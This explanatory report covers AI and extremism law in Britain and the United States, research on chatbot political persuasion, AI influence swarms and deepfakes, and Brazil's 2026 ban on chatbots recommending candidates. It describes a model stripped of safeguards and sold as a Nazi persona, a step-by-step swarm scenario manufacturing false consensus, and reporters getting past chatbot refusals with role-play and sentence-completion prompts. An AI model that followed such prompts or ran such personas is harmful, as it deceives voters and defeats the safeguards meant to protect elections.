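A terrorist chatbot is hard to define. If the offence covered anyone who knew that a model would sometimes produce terrorist content, it would catch the makers of every popular general-purpose model, since a few of their millions of users are bound to misuse them. It might also catch satirists. If it covered only models designed to produce content that breaks terrorism law, prosecutors would struggle to prove such a specific purpose. Hall therefore prefers an offence aimed at software designed to stir up hatred on grounds such as race or religion,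 which would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling the maker a terrorist.

Hall is cautious about whether Britain needs the offence yet. He writes in his report that there is "little evidence" that new laws are needed to address an existing problem, and that he knows of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation. New offences might also frighten developers away from Britain while failing to reach those overseas. But Hall thinks Parliament reacted too slowly to the internet. The Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to deal with terrorist content, defines that content by reference to terrorism offences, so any gap in the offences is also a gap in the companies' duties.

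More recent evidence strengthens Hall's argument. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports on tests of 162 AI models by Tech Against Terrorism. The researchers found that a self-described Nazi had taken a model with its safeguards removed, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number with special meaning for neo-Nazis. The model answered questions about explosives and biological toxins, and paid tribute to a named terrorist. If the seller adapted the model to give such instructions, existing law may cover him. If he adapted it only to win people over to Nazism, Hall's hatred offence would fill a gap in the law. The report does not show how many people used the chatbot or whether it changed anyone's views.

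In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, the home secretary, Mahmood (2025), accepted that terrorism law is difficult to apply to developers and data engineers. She agreed to include Hall's recommendation in her department's work on AI legislation, but did not commit to creating an offence.

In March 2026 the government proposed a different measure, which would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce harm from AI. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, writes in *Round 2* (2026) that the power seems intended to impose duties on providers. It would not make it illegal to possess a terrorist chatbot. He objected that Parliament could only accept or reject each regulation as a whole, and that the wording was broad enough to let ministers create new crimes.

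Hall planned to devote his last annual report to digital terrorism. In early July 2026, it was not among the latest reports on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website. He normally gives the home secretary a draft in November, and the government published his previous two the following July and April, so this one will probably appear in 2027. The former judge Rupert Jones will succeed him (Home Office, *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026).

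### Material support in the United States

American law concentrates on what people supply to terrorists. Section 2339B of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation that the government has designated. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if somebody dies as a result. Membership alone is not an offence under this section, and no federal statute lets the government ban a purely domestic group as Britain can.

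Material support means any property, "tangible or intangible", or any service, including training, expert advice, communications equipment and personnel. An AI agent is probably not personnel, because the statute defines personnel as "1 or more individuals". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in a different statute to mean a natural person, and noted that this is the word's ordinary meaning. Prosecutors would rarely need to argue that an agent is personnel, though, because software is intangible property and running an agent for a group is a service. Someone who operates the agent under the group's direction may also count as personnel.

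A supplier of material support must know either that the government has designated the organisation or that the organisation engages in terrorism. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the supplier need not intend to further terrorism. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two designated groups, one of them the LTTE, to pursue their aims peacefully, and the Court upheld the law even as applied to that teaching. But it said that "service" does not cover independent advocacy. An American who, on his own initiative, runs an AI agent to praise a foreign group would probably not be providing material support, but he would be if he coordinated the messages with the group.

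Section 2339A covers support for a list of terrorist crimes, whoever commits them, so it can apply to support for domestic extremists. The supplier must know or intend that the support will help someone prepare or carry out one of those crimes. The charges in the Terrorgram case included conspiring to provide this kind of support.

Providers rarely know enough to be guilty under either section. A company whose chatbot helps a Boko Haram fighter is providing a service to a member of a designated group, but it probably does not know who he is. A company aware of research showing that Boko Haram uses AI knows that it probably has such customers, but not which accounts are theirs. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) suggests that this general awareness is not enough. The Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters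 from their services. That was a civil case under a different provision, so it is only a guide. However, American courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, so a provider that strongly suspected a particular account but chose not to look would be in a weaker position.

### Who could be charged over the secretary's agent

The table applies British and American law to the secretary's agent and to a seller like the one Tech Against Terrorism found. "Banned" means proscribed in Britain or designated as a foreign terrorist organisation in the United States.

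| What happens | Who could face charges in Britain | Who could face charges in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary tells the agent to recruit for a banned group, and the provider does not know | The secretary | The secretary |
| The provider learns who the secretary is and keeps serving the account | The secretary and possibly the provider | The secretary and the provider |
| The secretary gives the agent lawful work, but it starts recruiting for a banned group | Probably nobody, unless the secretary finds out and lets it continue | Probably nobody, unless the secretary finds out and lets it continue |
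| A developer sells a chatbot that promotes a violent cause to lone users but gives no practical help with attacks | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, unless the developer works with a banned foreign group |

In the first case, a British prosecutor might not need to prove anything about the agent. The secretary belongs to a banned group, which is enough for a charge of membership. The agent's messages could support a second charge of inviting support, even though they were private, because that offence does not require publication. An American prosecutor would have to show that the secretary was working for or with the group. If the group were purely American, the prosecutor would need evidence of a planned crime, and ordinary recruitment might not be a crime.

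The provider in the second case is more exposed to prosecution in the United States, because knowingly supplying a service to a designated group is itself a crime. In Britain, a prosecutor could use the Serious Crime Act, which does not exclude the offence of inviting support for a banned group. The prosecutor would have to prove that the provider believed the secretary would commit the offence with its help, and the provider could argue that it had acted reasonably. That argument would be good if the provider had kept the account open for a few days because the police asked it to, but not if it simply wanted the subscription.

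The third case is where the law leaves a gap for AI agents. Suppose the secretary belongs to a lawful party and tells the agent to win votes, but another agent persuades it to promote a banned group, much as researchers have made agents express extreme views in simulations. The secretary has not invited anyone to support the banned group, and the provider has supplied an ordinary service. Hall's proposed offence would not apply either, because nobody designed the agent to spread hatred.

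The secretary's legal position changes once he reads the messages. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they have created. This principle comes from a case in which a man dropped a lit cigarette and did nothing when his mattress caught fire. Hall thinks it highly doubtful that the duty applies to a developer whose model produces terrorist content. The duty fits an operator somewhat better, because the secretary knows about this particular agent and can stop it by changing a password. But no precedent applies the duty to speech, and Hall thinks it must be rare for someone to become a terrorist by omission.

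Whoever ran the other agent is a better target for prosecutors. According to Hall, urging a chatbot to support terrorism is not an offence, so persuading the secretary's agent would not in itself be a crime. But if the person did it so that the agent would recruit humans, a prosecutor could argue that he had invited their support through the secretary's agent. To prove this, the police would have to trace the conversation between the two agents back to him.

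## How far can AI systems sway an election?

An AI agent that campaigns for a lawful party usually breaks no terrorism law, so the main question is how many votes it can change. In experiments, chatbots have changed people's political views more than advertisements normally do, and more than champion debaters could. But a campaign first has to get voters to talk to a chatbot, and there is little evidence so far that AI has decided an election.

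The secretary's agent could write to voters and argue with them one at a time, or publish fabricated content, such as a fake recording of the candidate's rival. The secretary could also run an AI swarm, whose many personas would make the candidate look more popular than he is. Researchers have tested one-to-one conversation much more thoroughly than fabricated content or swarms.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate or a policy

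Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the experiment, which was published in *Nature*. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to their political preferences. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

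Most of the movement came from people who had opposed the candidate at the start. Reports conflict on which side moved further. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, say that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points, while Trump voters moved 2.3 points.

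A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 on this scale dislikes her a little less but will still vote for Trump. Science News reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and Scientific American quotes a description of the shift as "not a huge effect". The same team found much larger shifts, of ten points or more, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People probably had weaker views about psychedelics than about Trump. A council election in which few voters know the candidates may resemble the ballot measure more than it does a presidential race, which would help the secretary's agent.

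*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that tried to change their view. Their views moved by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

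Talking to a model had a larger effect on participants than reading a 200-word argument written by the same model, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which made models 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual participant added less than one point, so a campaign may gain little from buying a detailed file on every voter. But the more persuasive models also made more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift views by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect, because telling one model to make things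 up did not make it more persuasive.

A provider cannot keep this ability to itself. The researchers took a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least a dozen replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the GPT-4o version OpenAI released in August 2024. The secretary would need some technical skill to copy the method, but not a large computing budget.

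### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot might be more persuasive than an advertisement but less persuasive than a good canvasser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations, without knowing whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the conversations were about ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far participants' views shifted on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

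| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, where they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved only slightly, a gain that could have been chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

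The AI's lead over debaters vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Participants were bad at noticing which claims were false. AI's advantage over a single expert therefore seems to come mainly from volume, which a messaging service could limit. But even a slowed AI can reach far more people than the few champion debaters can, because it can talk to thousands at once.

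In the fourth experiment, AI also outperformed human canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The result shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of a small bonus is an easier decision than changing one's vote.

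Most of the effect on political views faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that persuades somebody in January may have little effect on their views by autumn unless it keeps talking to them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or just irritate people.

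### From paid participants to an electorate

These experiments measure how a chatbot affects people once they are talking to it. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and the researchers gave them a chatbot and time to talk to it. A real voter can delete a campaign's message unread, or read it and then hear the opposite from a rival party the same evening. Voters who choose to talk to a party's chatbot will often already support that party, and Lin and colleagues found little effect on people who agreed with the chatbot. However, participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average.

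To estimate the effect on an election, one has to multiply the effect on each person by the share of voters reached and by the share of the effect that lasts:

change in vote share = e × r × d

Here e is the change in the candidate's vote share among people who have the conversation, r is the proportion of voters who have it, and d is the proportion of the effect left on polling day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secretary's town has 10,000 voters, that the agent has a proper conversation with 5% of them, that each conversation is worth 3 percentage points, and that a third of this survives until the election. The result is

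3 × 0.05 × ⅓ = 0.05 percentage points

or five votes. Applying the 3 points to the whole town would have suggested 300 votes, sixty times as many. If the five voters would otherwise have chosen the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by ten.

Ten votes do sometimes decide a council seat, and national contests can also be very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. The same calculation there would change the gap by about 6,000 votes. AI persuasion with a small average effect could therefore still do harm, but it would usually matter only where the result was already in doubt.

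The example's figure of 3 points is probably too high, because it refers to votes and the experiments measured attitudes. But if the agent held all its conversations the day before the election, almost the whole effect might last until the vote, and the candidate would gain up to fifteen votes instead of five. Fewer people might reply that day, though, because every other campaign would also be competing for their attention.

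A campaign with its own chatbot will find it hardest to raise r, the share of voters who talk to it. The provider of a popular chatbot does not have this problem, because voters already come to it with their own questions. In another invented case, 40% of voters discuss the election with the same assistant, and each conversation shifts the vote by only half a point. If a third of the effect survives, the result is 0.07 percentage points, more than the secretary's agent achieves with conversations six times as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain this sort of influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model could also be slanted without the company intending it or even noticing.

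### The case for doubting large effects

Long before chatbots, political scientists had reason to doubt that campaigns change many votes in general elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Other estimates are a little higher, and Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. Most voters in a general election already support a party, and a good argument from the other side rarely overcomes years of loyalty. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels.

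Attention is also scarce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that AI would mostly add to a supply of misinformation that already far exceeded demand. If people read a fixed number of political posts a day, a thousand more posts will mainly compete with one another. The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 fits this argument. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

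The older studies may understate how much AI can sway each voter. They mostly measured messages that people could not answer, or human canvassers who could visit a few dozen homes in an evening, whereas an AI agent can answer a voter's particular objection at any hour. The sceptics' point about attention still holds, because an agent cannot answer the objections of somebody who never opens the chat. Their point about loyalty partly holds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, but people can change their minds about a policy without abandoning their party.

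Some voters may also be harder to persuade if they suspect a chatbot of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and ChatGPT persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. A reputation for bias seems to matter more than a label identifying a message as AI-generated, since such labels did not make messages less persuasive in earlier research. A chatbot that openly belongs to a party would presumably be less persuasive too, which gives a campaign a motive to hide the connection.

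### Fabricated recordings and news

Fabricated content takes much less of a voter's time than a conversation with a chatbot. A fake recording can reach someone who would never debate a chatbot, and it can mislead them about a fact, such as whether a candidate has withdrawn. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

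AI also makes fabricated news easier to produce. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. This is good evidence that AI saved the campaign work, but it is not evidence that the extra articles changed anyone's vote. The sceptics would expect most of them to go unread.

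Exposing a fake does not always undo its effect. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may be happy to be found out, since voters who know that fakes are common may start to doubt genuine recordings too. A candidate caught on tape can then claim that the tape is fake.

### How an AI swarm would work

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that coordinate, keep lasting identities and memories, vary what they write, adapt to people's responses and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm would try to change what people believe about one another.

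Suppose the secretary starts with 200 personas a year before the council election. The agents first map the town's online groups to find out who talks to whom and what they care about. One persona joins a dog-walking group and another a parents' forum, and for months they talk mostly about dogs and schools. Then a central program gives all 200 a theme, such as the claim that the rival candidate wants to close the library. Each persona raises it in its own words and at a different time, and some like or answer the others' posts. The program tracks which version gets the most sympathy from real residents and passes it on to the other personas.

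Older networks of automated accounts were easier to catch because they posted the same sentences within the same minute, which unrelated people seldom do. An AI swarm would avoid that pattern.

The aim is to create a false consensus. A resident who sees fifty accounts complain about the library may reasonably take this as better evidence than one complaint. If forty of the accounts are the secretary's personas, the resident has heard from only eleven independent sources, the secretary and ten others. No persona has to win an argument with her or hold her attention for 14 minutes. She may then repeat the complaint to friends, who will trust it more because it comes from her.

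An AI swarm may partly get around the problem of reach by influencing people who have large audiences. Schroeder and colleagues discuss this in their 2026 paper on Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. A swarm there could reach only a minority directly, but that minority includes many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders who shape national debate. A radio presenter who mistakes a swarm for public opinion may pass its message on to listeners who have never been online. The reach calculation would miss those listeners if it counted only people who had seen the posts.

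A swarm could also affect an election without persuading any voters. Thousands of personas could abuse a candidate day and night, adapting to each reply, until she withdrew. The platform might not discover that the abuse was coordinated until after she was off the ballot.

### Which parts of a swarm already exist

Several parts of this scenario have happened separately. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including that of a rape survivor, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. AI personas can therefore enter a community and pass as human. However, the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting, and the accounts were not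 trying to create a consensus.

The pro-Kremlin sites of the Pravda network have copied articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the sites are aimed at programs that collect text for training AI models, so that later chatbots will repeat the claims. The attack on Hugging Face, which had no political aim, showed that large numbers of agents can coordinate.

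Schroeder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which humans choose the strategy and supply local knowledge while AI translates, varies the messages and maintains the personas. Such operations are already possible. The claims that swarms will run millions of small tests on their audience, change a community's language and values over several years, or develop their own norms are still predictions. Schroeder and colleagues also treat the harm to democracy as conditional, and think it would be smaller on platforms that do not reward coordinated posting.

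As with AI recruiters, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that swarms do not exist. But a swarm would have to keep hundreds of personas consistent for months, and a contradiction in one persona's posts, such as two different home towns, could lead investigators to the others.

### What happened in recent elections

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video made to look like a news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She had not withdrawn, and she won with 63% of first-preference votes. The fake did not change the winner, but a similar one might have mattered in a closer race or on the morning of the vote, when there would have been little time to correct it.

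The Dutch parliamentary election that month involved two of the channels. Two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party, the PVV, turned out to be running a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, a rival party leader. Wilders apologised. Because the law allows elected politicians to campaign, keeping out foreign agents or unregistered bots would not have stopped them.

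The Dutch data protection authority had also tested four chatbots as voting advisers. In 56% of cases they ranked either the PVV or Timmermans's alliance, GroenLinks–PvdA, first, largely regardless of the user's stated views. Both parties lost seats in the election. The PVV fell from 37 to 26 and GroenLinks–PvdA from 25 to 20. These losses are hard to reconcile with a large effect from chatbot advice, but they don't rule out a small one, since both parties might have lost more seats without that advice. Brazil later barred chatbots from recommending candidates.

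Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a covert campaign. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had won, after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. The services described networks of accounts and paid influencers, not autonomous agents, and did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won. A swarm of AI agents could cause a similar crisis without changing many votes if a court or a losing candidate believed it had changed many.

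American parties were using fabricated video well before the midterms of November 3, 2026. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a deepfake of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, saying words he had given to a news outlet off camera. A small label identified the video as AI-generated. A fact-checker would have confirmed the quotation, but the fabricated performance could still give viewers a false impression.

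It is too early to estimate reliably how far AI affected the midterms. States take months to update their records of who voted, and the platforms hold most of the data on who saw which posts. A narrow defeat in a district where a deepfake circulated would prove little by itself, because the weather or a local scandal could also account for a few hundred votes. A campaign could produce much better evidence by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacted. Researchers could then use public records to compare turnout between the voters it contacted and those it didn't, but they would have to ask people how they had voted, because the ballot is secret.

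## What happened when Brazil barred chatbots from recommending candidates?

Several leading chatbots kept ranking candidates after Brazil's electoral court banned the practice in March 2026. A study published two days before the October vote found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone, although they nearly always named the same candidate first. The tests behind these findings asked different questions and counted different things, so they don't show whether the rule worked slowly.

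The court aimed the rule at the companies behind the popular chatbots that voters already consult. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) notes that the election was Brazil's first major one since chatbots became widely available there.

### Whom the rule binds

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections and writes the detailed rules for them, which the law requires it to issue by March 5 of an election year. Its seven judges unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on March 2. The resolution amends an older regulation on election advertising. Under one new paragraph, companies that offer AI systems may not:

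- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances
- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly
- create or alter images that show a candidate in a nude or sexual scene
- produce election advertising that amounts to political violence against women

The ban applies even when a user asks for a recommendation. Judge Nunes Marques, who drafted the text, said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide whom to vote for.

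The second item is very broad if a court takes it literally, because a provider whose chatbot drafts a leaflet for a candidate has arguably favoured that candidate. But the same resolution requires campaigns to label AI-generated images and sound, so the judges evidently expected campaigns to use AI. A court would probably limit the ban to the answers that chatbots give voters, though the text contains no such limit.

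The ban applies to providers, so a voter who asks a chatbot for a recommendation breaks no rule. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home to compare candidates is probably outside the ban too, because nobody is offering it as a service. If he put the same model on a public website, he would become a provider.

A separate article covers AI agents that campaign through their own social media profiles. A court can order a platform to remove a fake or automated profile if it is repeatedly used to commit electoral crimes or spread claims that the electoral courts have found to be false or badly misleading. Platforms may delete such profiles without a court order, but they can decline to if they give reasons. The secretary's agent praises its candidate without making false claims, so it might stay online.

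### How the rules on synthetic media differ

The resolution also tightened Brazil's rules on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound made or altered with AI. The rules mainly bind people who publish election advertising, who must disclose that the content is synthetic and name the technology they used. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that nobody may post new synthetic content using a candidate's image or voice, even if it is labelled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

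Prosecutors and rival campaigns should find it easier to act on a deepfake than on a chatbot's answer. The deepfake leaves a public copy, whereas the answer appears on one person's screen and the next person to ask may get a different one. Folha de Pernambuco's *TSE proíbe IA de recomendar candidatos e veta conteúdos sintéticos* (2026) explains that a judge can also make the publisher of synthetic media prove how they used AI and that the content is true, if the complainant would find manipulation too hard to prove. That power does not cover the chatbot ban. A complainant would need evidence such as saved conversations, and would have to show that the provider, not a leading question, was responsible for the ranking.

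### Compliance plans and penalties

In an ordinance dated July 27, the court told providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by August 16, the day campaigning officially began (TSE, 2026). The court can ask smaller providers that matter to the election for a simpler plan. Small providers that file no plan must still obey the ban.

A chatbot provider's plan must describe the safeguards that stop the system from commenting on candidates or generating content that favours them. It must also explain how the company counters attempts to get around those safeguards, and how often it tests them before and during the campaign. The court can order a technical audit to check the company's claims. OpenAI filed its plan on the last permitted day (OpenAI, 2026).

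A large provider that misses the deadline has five working days to file. Until it does, the court names it publicly, can demand the missing information directly, and bars it from the registers that companies must join to sell paid promotion of election content. Being barred would hurt a social network's business but would cost nothing to a chatbot company that carries no election advertising.

The resolution sets no fine for breaking the chatbot ban. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the court could impose a daily fine on a provider, but that no rule sets the amount and the company could challenge it. The ordinance also allows complaints under Brazil's general election law. Bad publicity may matter more than a fine or a complaint to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

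### What the tests found

Chatbots were still ranking politicians soon after the court approved the rule. By March 12, the fact-checking site Aos Fatos (2026) had logged answers in which one chatbot ranked presidential hopefuls by how well prepared they were. It put Senator Flávio Bolsonaro fifth and former first lady Michelle Bolsonaro sixth, then offered further rankings by intelligence, management skill and likely benefit to the economy.

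In April, AFP asked chatbots who the best candidates for the 2026 elections were, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all produced rankings within seconds, according to Swissinfo's *Chatbots de IA geram preocupação de influência antes das eleições brasileiras* (2026). ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the best "technically", although Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, had already ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. The test shows that the ban had not stopped chatbots from ranking candidates, but AFP did not say how many times it asked, so it is unclear how often they did so.

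The most systematic figures come from *Boca de IA* (2026), a series of tests by ITS Rio, a technology research institute in Rio de Janeiro. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven tools and asked every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier chats could not influence the answers. They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. They also asked who was the best candidate for governor in each of five states. They counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, whatever the criterion.

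ITS Rio says it ran the first round of tests in March, before the court published the rule, so those answers did not breach it and serve as a baseline. Exame (2026) dates the tests to March and April, in which case ITS Rio may have run some after publication. ITS Rio repeated the tests in May, about two months after the rule took effect.

| Tool | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
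|---|---|---|
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Rankings became more common after the ban, the opposite of what the court wanted. But Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without it, the average fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced the model behind its assistant in early April, and ITS Rio thinks this may explain why a tool that used to avoid political questions began to answer them with lists and tables.

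The samples were also small. Most of the percentages fit eleven answers per tool, so one answer changes a tool's score by nine points, and ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is probably a single answer. There are also eleven questions about candidates if one includes "Who are the candidates for president?", and any answer to that question has to list names in some order.

BBC News Brasil asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok three questions several times each, in a test that Correio Braziliense republished. When the reporters asked for the best candidate in a single name, ChatGPT and Gemini refused, while Grok answered "Tarcísio de Freitas", "Bolsonaro" or "none" in different attempts. Only Grok ever ranked the candidates from best to worst, though it usually declined. When the reporters asked who was best and why, ChatGPT gave criteria without names, and Gemini grouped the politicians by ideology.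 Grok said no candidate was objectively best, but in some attempts it then argued for Freitas.

The campaign group Eko tested whether chatbots' answers depended on the user's politics. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reports that its researchers invented a right-wing voter, a progressive voter and a neutral one. Between June 24 and July 1, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions as each voter. Some answers recommended candidates, and some changed with the voter's stated views. Eko's percentages measure factual errors, not rankings. Meta AI was partly or wholly wrong in 24% of its answers, ChatGPT and Grok in 12%, and Gemini in 8%.

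In September, the research centre InternetLab reported that AI tools had been reinforcing distrust of Brazil's electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). The ban on favouring candidates does not clearly cover this, because an answer can cast doubt on voting machines without mentioning any candidate. Such an answer could still help one side, since the court had earlier barred former president Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, from office for spreading false claims about the voting system.

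The Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, published its study on October 2. The chatbots avoided telling people how to vote, but they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, says this is not a sign of political preference. That seems right, because Lula was the sitting president and led many of the polls, and either fact could explain the order. Alphabetical order doesn't explain it, since Flávio Bolsonaro would come first by forename or surname.

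### Why the results are not a trend

The difference between the May and October results may lie largely in what the researchers counted. Rankings appeared in 66% of answers in March and 78% in May, while open recommendations were almost absent in October. ITS Rio would count an answer that listed the candidates in poll order as a ranking, but FGV could treat the same answer as containing no recommendation.

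The wording of the questions matters just as much. ChatGPT gave AFP a ranking in April when asked for the "best candidates", but refused when BBC News Brasil asked for one name. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, or the different wording may have led to different responses. The tests cannot show which explanation is right. AFP and the BBC also did not test Claude, DeepSeek, Perplexity or Meta AI, and three of these four had the largest score changes in ITS Rio's tests.

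Chatbots also had to guess who would run until parties chose their candidates in July and August, and they might go on listing somebody who had dropped out. By October there was an official list. A provider could argue that the ban did not cover the earlier answers, because the paragraph mentions "candidates" but not "pre-candidates", which other parts of the resolution mention separately. A court might reject that argument, since the ban also covers parties and any form of electoral favouritism.

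To measure the rule's effect, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same questions many times before and after it came into force, and have people score the answers without knowing their dates. They would also need to track model changes, as Meta's case shows. Nascimento (2026) argued in August, in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, that Brazil had a rule but still lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it.

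### When does a list become favouritism?

Providers can train a chatbot to refuse a plain request for voting advice, but users can ask in other ways. When a chatbot refused, the BBC's reporters told it to imagine being a person who had to vote, or to finish a sentence by naming the best candidate. ChatGPT was the most resistant to these prompts. Grok favored Flávio Bolsonaro over Lula in some answers and described Lula's record as "too heavy".

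Caio Vieira Machado, a researcher at Harvard, described this to the BBC as a game of cat and mouse. A company may give its model a list of candidates it must not recommend, but the model may still recommend a party to a user who asks about parties. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at FGV, added that a campaign could publish large amounts of material for chatbots to find, which might make their answers about its candidate more favorable without the provider's help.

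An answer can favour a candidate without recommending one. ITS Rio found the rule's four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest and prioritise) unclear, and adopted its own strict reading because there was no settled case law. On that reading, almost any list of candidates is a breach. A list must have an order, and any order favours somebody. One of Perplexity's answers in May included both opinion polls and the betting site Polymarket. Lula led in most of the polls, but Flávio Bolsonaro led on Polymarket, so who came first would depend on the source used.

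Leaving a candidate out may matter more than ranking him third. ITS Rio noticed that candidates with little support in the polls rarely appeared in the answers. A voter who had never heard of a small party would not learn about it from those answers, but listing every candidate would make the main contenders harder to find among names most users do not want.

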